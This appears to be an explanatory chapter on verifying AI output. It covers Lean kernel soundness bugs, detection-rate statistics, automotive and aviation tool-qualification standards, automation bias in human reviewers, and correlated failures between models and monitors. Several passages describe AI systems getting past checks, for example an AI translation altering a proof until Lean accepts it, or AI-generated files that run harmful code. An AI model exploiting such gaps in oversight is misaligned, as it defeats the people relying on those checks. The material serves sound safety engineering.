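Proof checkers can accept invalid proofs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one part of certain definitions, while nanoda inspected that part but failed to check a name there. The proof contained an expression that got past both checkers. The current version of nanoda already had a fix, and Lean's developers released one for the kernel an hour after receiving a report that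 isolated its bug.

A flaw like this is worse than an inaccurate balance, because once a kernel accepts a single contradiction, it can be used to prove any statement. The detection rate then drops from practically 100% to zero for anyone who exploits the flaw.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that second checkers were worthwhile, because he knew of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI cybersecurity model had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. People had gone looking for these mistakes, so they are not quite the cases Paulson asked for, but they show that a second checker can catch errors the first misses.

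*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) introduced con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to take Claude's work on trust, though a bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still introduce errors. To guard against that, Breitner had AI translate the checker into a second programming language with a different compiler. When Breitner (2026) wrote *Riemann con leche*, he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

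Initially, the versions of con-leche that came with Lean gave no verdict on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it uses a construction they did not support. A newer version accepted it. Withholding a verdict on a proof the checker cannot handle delays its users but lets no false theorem through.

Every proof also depends on axioms, statements it assumes without proof. Anyone writing a Lean file can add any axiom, including the theorem being proved, and the kernel will accept what follows from it. Users therefore have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland and Rubinstein found only the three standard axioms. The first treats logically equivalent statements as equal, the second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof treat objects as equal after a definition has grouped them together.

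No checker can tell whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. In the real theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. This error would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. An error that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass every check but establish something nobody had asked about.

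The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case. Its formal statement takes two lines: apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and excluding the special point 1, every zero has real part ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported adding a formal statement to Mathlib more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. Other statements are much harder to verify. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof that an AI company has also formalised, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did,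 but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

When a proof is written in ordinary language and then translated into Lean, Lean checks only the translation, so anyone who wants to rely on the written proof needs separate evidence for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI doing the translation may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof.

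Finally, a file can do harm while it is being checked. Compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, which could in theory delete the user's data, and the kernel guards only against false theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends building them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and then checking an exported copy outside it. The second of the seven conditions, that every output that could do harm goes through a check, therefore takes some care to meet even in pure mathematics.

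### From errors caught to errors missed

For a vial, the best check available is a balance or something similar, and some errors will get past it. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful errors that a check catches before they take effect. A harmful error here means that the network accepts a vial outside the limits. The *residual error rate*, the share of all outputs that are harmfully wrong and still pass, is then

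residual error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If the network makes a harmful error on 2% of vials and the check catches 95% of those errors, 0.1% of vials are bad but still pass, or 10 in a batch of 10,000. If the check catches only half of the errors, 1% do, or 100 vials.

The plant can't tell which of these situations it is in from the number of errors caught. Suppose the check stops 190 bad vials in a batch. If it detects 95% of bad vials, there were 200 and 10 got through. If it detects 50%, there were 380 and 190 got through. Both cases produce the same list of caught errors, though a manager may well take a long list as a sign that the check is working.

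An assessor who assumes nothing about the model has to set its error rate at 100%. The residual error rate can then be as high as 1 minus the detection rate, so a check that catches 95% of errors guarantees only that, on average, no more than 500 vials in 10,000 are bad. To guarantee 10 or fewer, it would have to catch 99.9%. Most operators who use a weaker check are therefore also relying on the model being right most of the time, and they should say how they estimated its error rate. They can estimate it from the check's own records, but only once they know the detection rate.

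To measure that rate, engineers can plant errors, for example by putting vials they know to be short on the line, and count how many the check stops. A check that catches a share d of such errors has a chance dⁿ of catching all n planted ones. With d = 0.99, that chance first falls below 5% at n = 299. So if the check catches all 299, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 99%, because a worse check would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so well. To show a rate of 95% they need only 59 planted errors, but for 99.9% they need 2,995. To allow for one miss and still show 99%, they need 473. They have to choose the number before they start, since adding vials until the result looks good would make the calculation invalid.

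The calculation also assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. This is easy to arrange when the check is a balance, because a vial that holds 9.5 mL weighs practically the same with or without a ring of foam. If the check is a second camera, the engineers would have to plant vials with foam, droplets on the glass and whatever else confuses the network, in realistic proportions. To do that, they have to know how the network fails, which is some of the knowledge the operator hoped to do without. Engineers need less of this knowledge when the check measures the relevant quantity more directly.

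### What a sample can find

Suppose the plant weighs 125 randomly chosen vials from each batch and holds the batch back if any of them is bad. If 1% of the vials are bad, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹²⁵, or about 72%. If 0.01% are bad, which is one vial in a batch of 10,000, the chance is about 1%. To have a 95% chance of finding that one vial, the plant would have to weigh 9,500, so weighing the whole batch would take little more work.

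Over many batches, though, samples can show how rare the errors are. If the plant weighs 125 vials from each of 100 batches and none of the 12,500 is bad, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.024% of vials are bad, as long as the line hasn't changed in the meantime. Even below that rate, a batch of 10,000 could contain two bad vials. The evidence also comes too late for patients who received vials from the sampled batches, which have already shipped.

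### When the missed errors are the worst ones

A single detection rate counts all harmful errors equally. Suppose the network wrongly accepts 200 vials in one batch. Of these, 190 hold 9.75 mL and have a clean surface, and 10 hold only 9.0 mL but have foam that hides the shortfall. Five patients share each vial, and the last gets 1.75 mL instead of 2 mL from one of the 190, but only 1 mL from one of the 10. A second camera catches all 190 and misses all 10, so its detection rate is 95% even though it misses the most harmful errors. A crude balance that catches all 10 of the worst vials and 180 of the others has the same detection rate, but it is better for patients because the vials it misses are each only 0.25 mL short.

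McConnell and colleagues trace partial checks on multiplication back to the medieval mathematician al-Khwarizmi. One such check, casting out nines, replaces each number with the sum of its digits and repeats this until a single digit is left. For 47 × 23 = 1081, the factors become 2 and 5, their product 10 becomes 1, and 1081 also becomes 1, so the result passes. The incorrect result 1801 passes too, because swapping digits does not change their sum. Someone who tested the check with random errors would measure a detection rate of about 89%, but the rate is zero for swapped digits, which are among the most common mistakes people make when copying numbers.

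The remedy is to sort errors by harm, and by cause where cause affects the check, and to estimate the error rate and detection rate separately for each group. The plant can then set a strict limit for vials that are half a dose short and a looser one for vials barely outside the tolerance. This takes more planted errors, because the plant needs 299 in each group for which it wants to show 99% detection.

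### When safety standards let a tool go unexamined

Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have faced a similar problem for decades. Their engineers use compilers, code generators and test programs written outside the project, and a fault in one of these tools can cause a fault in a brake or an autopilot. Because examining every tool in depth would be very expensive, the safety standards in both industries let a team skip *qualification*, the process of showing that a tool is fit for the job, if other steps would catch its errors.

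ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a team answer two questions for each way it uses a tool. *Tool impact* (TI) is about whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related system, or fail to detect one that is already there. If the team can argue that it could not, the class is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. *Tool error detection* (TD) is about how confident the team is that its process would prevent or detect the malfunction. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium, and TD3 for everything else. The answers determine the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

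| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1 the tool needs no qualification. At the other two levels the team must qualify it, for example by testing it systematically or by assessing how its supplier developed it. The standard's recommended methods depend on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle system would be. The name "tool confidence level" is a little misleading, because a high level means that the team needs more evidence about the tool, not that it has more confidence in it.

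The aviation standard DO-178C reaches a similar result in a different way. It requires teams to verify airborne software through reviews, tests based on the requirements and other means. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of these processes and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. A companion document, DO-330, sets out what the team has to show for each of five qualification levels. The strictest, TQL-1, applies to a tool that generates code for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A tool that could at worst fail to detect an error usually falls under the most lenient level, TQL-5.

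Suppose a team wants a large language model to write part of the program that controls a car's brakes. The model's output goes into a safety-related system, so the class is TI2. If engineers review each function against its requirements, test it thoroughly and run the whole program on the real hardware, the team can argue for TD1. That gives TCL1, and nobody has to evaluate the model. In aviation, the team would not have to qualify the model if it verified all the generated code as fully as code written by hand. This exemption matters because qualifying such a model at TQL-1 looks close to impossible. The team would have to trace the tool's own code to detailed requirements, and nobody can do that for billions of trained weights.

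Both standards therefore accept the operator's argument in principle, provided the checking stays complete. A team that adopts the model to save time and then shortens its reviews loses the exemption. If it replaces some of the reviews with an automatic code analyser, it has to classify the analyser too, as a tool that could fail to detect an error. The check then needs evaluating instead of the model, as in Lean, but a code analyser looks for certain kinds of fault and does not prove that the brakes will work.

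The standards have two gaps that matter more for a language model than for a compiler. The first is that "high confidence" in ISO 26262 is a matter of judgement, so two teams could put the same review process in different classes without either having counted what it misses. A team could settle the matter by planting 299 faults and counting how many its reviewers find. The second gap is that the exemption depends only on the detection rate, not on how often the tool is wrong. To use invented numbers, if programmers make a dangerous mistake in 1% of functions and the team's checks catch 90% of these, one dangerous mistake remains in 1,000 functions. If a language model makes such mistakes in 5% of functions and the checks catch them equally well, five remain. The team can claim TCL1 in both cases, even though the car is less safe in the second.

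## Human review as the check

The checks on the brake software consisted largely of engineers reading code. When people use AI, the main check is often a person reading the output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, cites a study in which Pan and colleagues found that 74% of 86 AI systems in actual use relied primarily on human evaluation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every legal regime for automated decisions depends on human oversight as its safeguard.

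Human review is an appealing check because a person can review almost any kind of output, may notice a fault that nobody thought to specify, and can take responsibility for the decision. But a person's detection rate changes with skill, workload, the time available and how often the model has been right recently, whereas a balance catches underfilled vials at nearly the same rate all week. A signed approval form doesn't show how likely the reviewer was to catch a fault.

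### Three tasks that people call review

Suppose the plant has no balance and an inspector reviews the network's readings instead. The inspector sees a photograph of a vial and the reading, 10.0 mL.

The inspector might only judge whether the reading looks reasonable, which works like a plausibility limit and misses the same errors.

A more careful inspector checks the reading by finding the liquid's surface under the foam and comparing it with the height expected for 10 mL. This can reveal that the vial holds only 9.5 mL, but the inspector already knows which answer to expect and may stop looking once something in the picture seems to fit it.

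The inspector can also estimate the volume before seeing the network's reading, and compare the two afterwards. The network then can't influence the estimate, but the plant has to do the whole job twice. Anyone who works from the photograph will still misjudge the volume if the vial is slightly too wide inside.

A procedure that says "a qualified person reviews the result" could mean any of these, though the California draft does not accept the first.

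### What professionals do with wrong advice

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers call this *automation bias* and first described it in aviation. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest estimate for medicine comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

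| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. But even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the images wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

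*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

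These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the altered cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some presumably never saw the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that it wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

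Programmers did no better with errors that were hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the automatic tests, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking reviewers how sure they are does little to reveal missed defects. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

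Checking against evidence can also fail if the model has chosen the evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. The researchers did not plant CORA's errors. In 48 cases, a physician had started with the right answer and CORA disagreed. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive passages at random, but the mechanism is plausible because a passage about the right disease can seem to support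 the wrong treatment.

Explanations may not fully protect human reviewers from a model's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Experience sometimes protects reviewers from a model's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI marked bulging blood vessels on brain scans that had none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without the marks. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were misled, so an assessor can't infer a reviewer's detection rate from years in the job.

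### Better on average, but not necessarily a good check

Many studies have found that people benefit from AI. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* concludes that clinicians who use AI often do better than either clinicians or AI alone. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* reaches a similar conclusion, citing examples such as a study in which AI drafts of chest X-ray reports made radiologists faster and improved their sensitivity (the share of abnormalities they found).

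Such teams may not be typical. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the team outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, who averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% without AI. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either team, though the difference could be due to chance.

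These results are good reasons to give doctors AI, but an assessor who wants to credit a doctor as a check on AI needs to know how often the final answer is right when the model is wrong. We can calculate this from the counts that Chanda and colleagues published. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. But CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians gave the right final answer in only 31 of those, about a third. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA had been right. CORA alone was correct 87.5% of the time, so human review lowered accuracy. The physicians were not supposed to consult textbooks or colleagues, and reviewers who can do so might perform better.

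### How rare errors erode attention

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for days begins to expect that nothing is wrong. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured this effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of images showing cancer from 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an added case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier.

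The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But if the radiologists had tried harder in one setting, it should have been the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

Better models make fewer errors, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns that this can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose, with invented rates, that a new model is wrong in 0.2% of cases instead of 2%, and that the reviewer misses 30% of the errors instead of 12% because they are rarer. The error rate after review falls from 0.24% to 0.06%, a fourfold reduction, while the model's own error rate falls tenfold.

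A recent failure by the agent can restore a reviewer's attention, but apparently not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed a planted defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, and in 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between.

### Measuring a reviewer like an instrument

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant some. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues used 200 radiology reports with planted errors, such as omissions or confusion of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. Reviewers who know about such a test may be unusually alert, so it is better to mix the errors into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggest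 that hospitals could do this routinely. Someone has to prevent a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it, and keep planted errors rare enough not to change the reviewer's habits.

A blind first reading, in which the reviewer records an answer before seeing the model's, can be done on a sample of cases to measure how often the reviewer gives up a right answer after seeing a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found that participants abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make participants abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

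Blinding has to apply to both the physician and the AI. Everett and colleagues had told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but found signs that the answer influenced it anyway. Blinding also doesn't help if the case itself misleads both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied 260 simulated consultations with 13 family physicians. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, but physicians often made the same mistake as the AI even without seeing its suggestion.

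Time per item is easy to record, and a very short time can rule out serious review, since nobody checks a 40-page file in 20 seconds. A long time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have taken a break, but it is still informative. Programmers who resolved the planted defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed them spent 5.8. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, AI support cut the time for two radiologists to read an examination from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity fell by 7%, although there were also fewer false alarms.

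A reviewer's rejection rate can set an upper limit on the share of a model's errors that the reviewer catches. If other evidence shows that the model is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer rejects only 0.1% of its outputs, the reviewer catches at most one error in twenty. A high rejection rate does not prove that the reviewer catches most errors, since the reviewer may be rejecting correct outputs.

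### One error a week

Suppose a model makes one harmful error in every 500 reports it drafts, and a reviewer checks 100 reports a day. The reviewer then encounters one harmful error in a five-day week. This workload is realistic, since *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* states that senior radiologists at large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average.

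At that pace, it would take more than a year to collect 59 errors, the number a check must catch without a miss to show a detection rate of 95%. The 299 needed for 99% would take almost six years, by which time both the model and the reviewer would probably have changed. A more basic problem is that nobody knows about a natural error the reviewer misses unless a second person examines the same reports.

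If the hospital plants one error a day, it has 59 after about 12 weeks, and errors still make up only about 1.2% of the reports. A human reviewer is unlikely to catch all 59, so the hospital should plan to estimate the detection rate rather than rely on a perfect score. If the reviewer catches 47, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 88%. The residual error rate is then 0.2% × 0.2 = 0.04%, or four harmful errors in 10,000 reports, though the uncertainty in the detection rate means the true figure could plausibly be from two to six. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, but the hospital can now compare the estimate with its limit.

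### When a reviewer earns credit

An assessor can start by calculating how much time the reviewer has for each report. A reviewer who handles one hundred reports in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, even without breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer cannot properly check every report, however competent they are.

The reviewer also needs evidence that could reveal the error and that the model did not select. For a radiology report, this is the scan itself. For the vial inspector, it might be a second photograph from another angle or, better, the vial's weight measured on a balance.

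Competence means skill at this particular task. The training records that draft Annex 22 would require are useful but do not show how many errors a person catches. In the experiments, beginner programmers fixed 17% of the planted defects and senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the planted mistakes in reports. That range is too wide for an assessor to apply a figure from it to other reviewers, so the operator has to measure how well its own reviewers catch the failures that matter. If an inspector catches every empty vial but only four in ten of those with foam, the plant can rely on the inspector for empty vials but needs another check for foam. If the manager raises the inspector's quota from 100 vials a day to 200, the plant has to measure again.

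## Showing that the model and its checks do not fail together

Suppose the plant addresses the foam problem by adding a second camera with its own neural network, and releases a vial only if both networks accept it. Each network misreads one vial in 1,000 badly enough to do harm. If the networks fail independently, meaning that an error by one does not change the probability of an error by the other, the probability that both misread the same vial is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

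Now suppose that 1% of vials contain foam, and that each network misreads a tenth of those and no others. Each still misreads one vial in 1,000, but both misread the same vial with a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent across all vials. This calculation still assumes that the networks fail independently among the foamy vials. If the same bubbles always mislead both, they fail together once in 1,000, and the second camera provides no extra protection.

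Testing each network separately can't distinguish these cases, because each network's error rate is one in 1,000 in all of them. A correlation coefficient can also be misleading. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two networks that always fail together. In the case with one joint failure in 10,000, it is only about 0.1. When errors are rare, a weak correlation is enough to make the product of the two error rates far too low as an estimate of joint failures.

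Foam could lead to a *common-cause failure*, in which two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. A failing lamp or a mislabelled set of training vials could do the same.

### How shared difficulty enters the formula

The same reasoning works for any mixture of easy and hard cases. Let θ_A be the probability that the model fails on a particular case, and θ_B the probability that the check fails on it. Their averages over all cases in use are the overall failure rates p_A and p_B. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quote a formula that Littlewood and Miller derived in 1989:

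P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for the check too. In the foam example it is 0.000099, so it accounts for almost all of the joint failures.

The correlation between failures can also be negative. Suppose the network errs only on vials that contain foam, the balance used to check it errs only when the outside of the glass is wet, and wet vials never contain foam. The network and the balance then never fail on the same vial, which is better than if their failures were independent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that negative correlation can occur when developers deliberately use different methods, but that experimental evidence is scarce. The possibility is still a good reason to prefer a balance to a second camera.

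An assessor can't work out the covariance from separate tests of the model and the check. The detection rate accounts for it only if engineers measure that rate on errors the model really makes. To show how much this matters, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests dividing the share of the model's own errors that the check misses by the share it misses among errors planted without regard to the model. If the model and the check fail independently, the ratio should be 1. In the foam example, the second network misreads 10% of the vials that the first one misreads, but only 0.1% of all vials, so the equivalent ratio is 100.

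The plant can measure joint failures directly if they are fairly common. But to show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in a million cases, it would need about three million cases without one. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

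### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

The plant might have separate teams build the two networks in the hope of avoiding shared errors. Software engineers had the same hope for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program from one specification and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

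Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing them. Each program used radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right in more than 99% of the tests. But in 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed on the same input. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

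About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Programs from both universities shared faults, so separate teaching hadn't prevented them.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which data were available, and that the critics had never tested independence statistically. A NASA-led group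 that included one of the critics later wrote 20 programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small program, so it can't show how all software behaves, and they did not claim that it could. Redundancy did help in their tests. A single version failed about 700 times in a million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. A second or third version can therefore be well worth having, but an assessor can't calculate its benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

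### A check simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is legitimate. It grew out of work on Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults, and regulators required only that it fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never fail in a critical way, however long it runs.

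On the filling line, the network would be the complex part, and a balance that ejects bad vials would be the simple one. No balance is exact, so the plant would have to define a critical failure as passing a vial more than, say, 0.03 mL outside the limits. Such a vial gets through only if the network misreads it and the balance is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect check, namely that it fails every time the model does. If q is the probability that the check is imperfect, this gives

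P(both fail) ≤ p_A × q

With p_A = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. The formula needs no covariance term because the balance's perfection does not vary from vial to vial. Foam can make the network more likely to fail, but it can't change whether the balance has a design fault.

The 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities, not the rate at which this particular balance and network let bad vials through. There is a 99% probability that the balance is perfect and nothing gets through, and a 1% probability that it is imperfect and up to one vial in 1,000 may get through in every batch until somebody notices. A company with hundreds of different checks could rely on the average, but a plant with one line has to decide whether it can accept that 1%.

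The bound also depends on demanding assumptions. The model's failure rate has to come from tests that resemble real use, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about 10⁻⁴. The 1% has to come from testing and analysing the check, ideally with a formal proof, and a single critical failure disproves that the check is perfect. The bug in Lean's kernel shows that even a fairly small program that many experts rely on may not be perfect. A second neural network could hardly serve as the check, because nobody could credibly claim that it will never fail.

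Finally, the two parts must share almost nothing. For whatever they do share, such as a misunderstood requirement, Littlewood and Rushby add the probability C of a common-cause fault:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit UK guidance recommends for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems. The total in the example is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making the network ten times as reliable would reduce the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so beyond a certain point, improving the model barely lowers it.

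### When the assessor's beliefs depend on each other

The bound treats p_A and q as known, but an assessor can only estimate them, and a reason to doubt one may be a reason to doubt the other. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) discusses this remaining difficulty. For example, if the network keeps failing in tests, the task may be harder than expected, and the balance is then less likely to be perfect.

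Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood the task. If they did, the model would fail once in 100 cases and the check would have a 10% chance of being imperfect; otherwise, neither would ever fail. On average, p_A is still 10⁻³ and q is still 10⁻², but the average of their product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, ten times the earlier result. The foam problem can therefore also arise in the assessor's beliefs.

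The term C is one way to deal with this, provided it covers everything that links the two estimates. Littlewood and Povyakalo later derived a bound that needs only the assessor's separate beliefs about p_A and q, but it is more pessimistic.

Perfection is also hard to support with experience. Even an endless record of success might come from a check that is only nearly perfect, so in the worst case the record does not raise confidence in perfection. Zhao and colleagues therefore also consider "quasi-perfect" checks, whose failure rate is below some tiny value ε. If q is now the probability that the check is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes ε × (1 − q) + p_A × q. A reactor protection system that must act twice a year for 50 years could use ε = 10⁻⁴, which gives it about a 99% chance of never failing in that time. A plant that fills 10,000 vials per batch would need a far smaller ε.

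### The cost of false alarms

If either the network or the balance can reject a vial, the plant misses fewer bad vials but discards more good ones. If each wrongly rejects 0.5% of the good vials, and rarely the same ones, the plant loses about 100 good vials per batch. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs much more, and a check that wrongly overrides an aircraft's controls could itself cause an accident. Operators who see frequent false alarms may also loosen the limits or switch the check off, and then the calculated bound no longer applies.

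### Monitors that take over

Some models act continuously, so nobody can hold back each output for inspection. Engineers can instead add a *runtime monitor*, which checks the system as it runs and intervenes before it leaves safe limits. In a self-driving car, a neural network might choose the speed while a short program calculates, many times a second, whether the car could still stop before reaching the nearest obstacle. If the margin becomes too small, the program disconnects the network and brakes. Littlewood and Rushby mention similar monitors in aircraft, and heart pacemakers in which a simple hardware circuit backs up more complex software.

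The fallback has to be safe in any situation where it takes over. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its monitor needs a simpler controller that can keep the aircraft flying. The monitor also needs reliable information. If it shares a radar with the network and the radar misses a parked lorry, the network won't slow the car down and the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. That software had no separately designed backup, although Airbus uses diverse software elsewhere in its flight controls.

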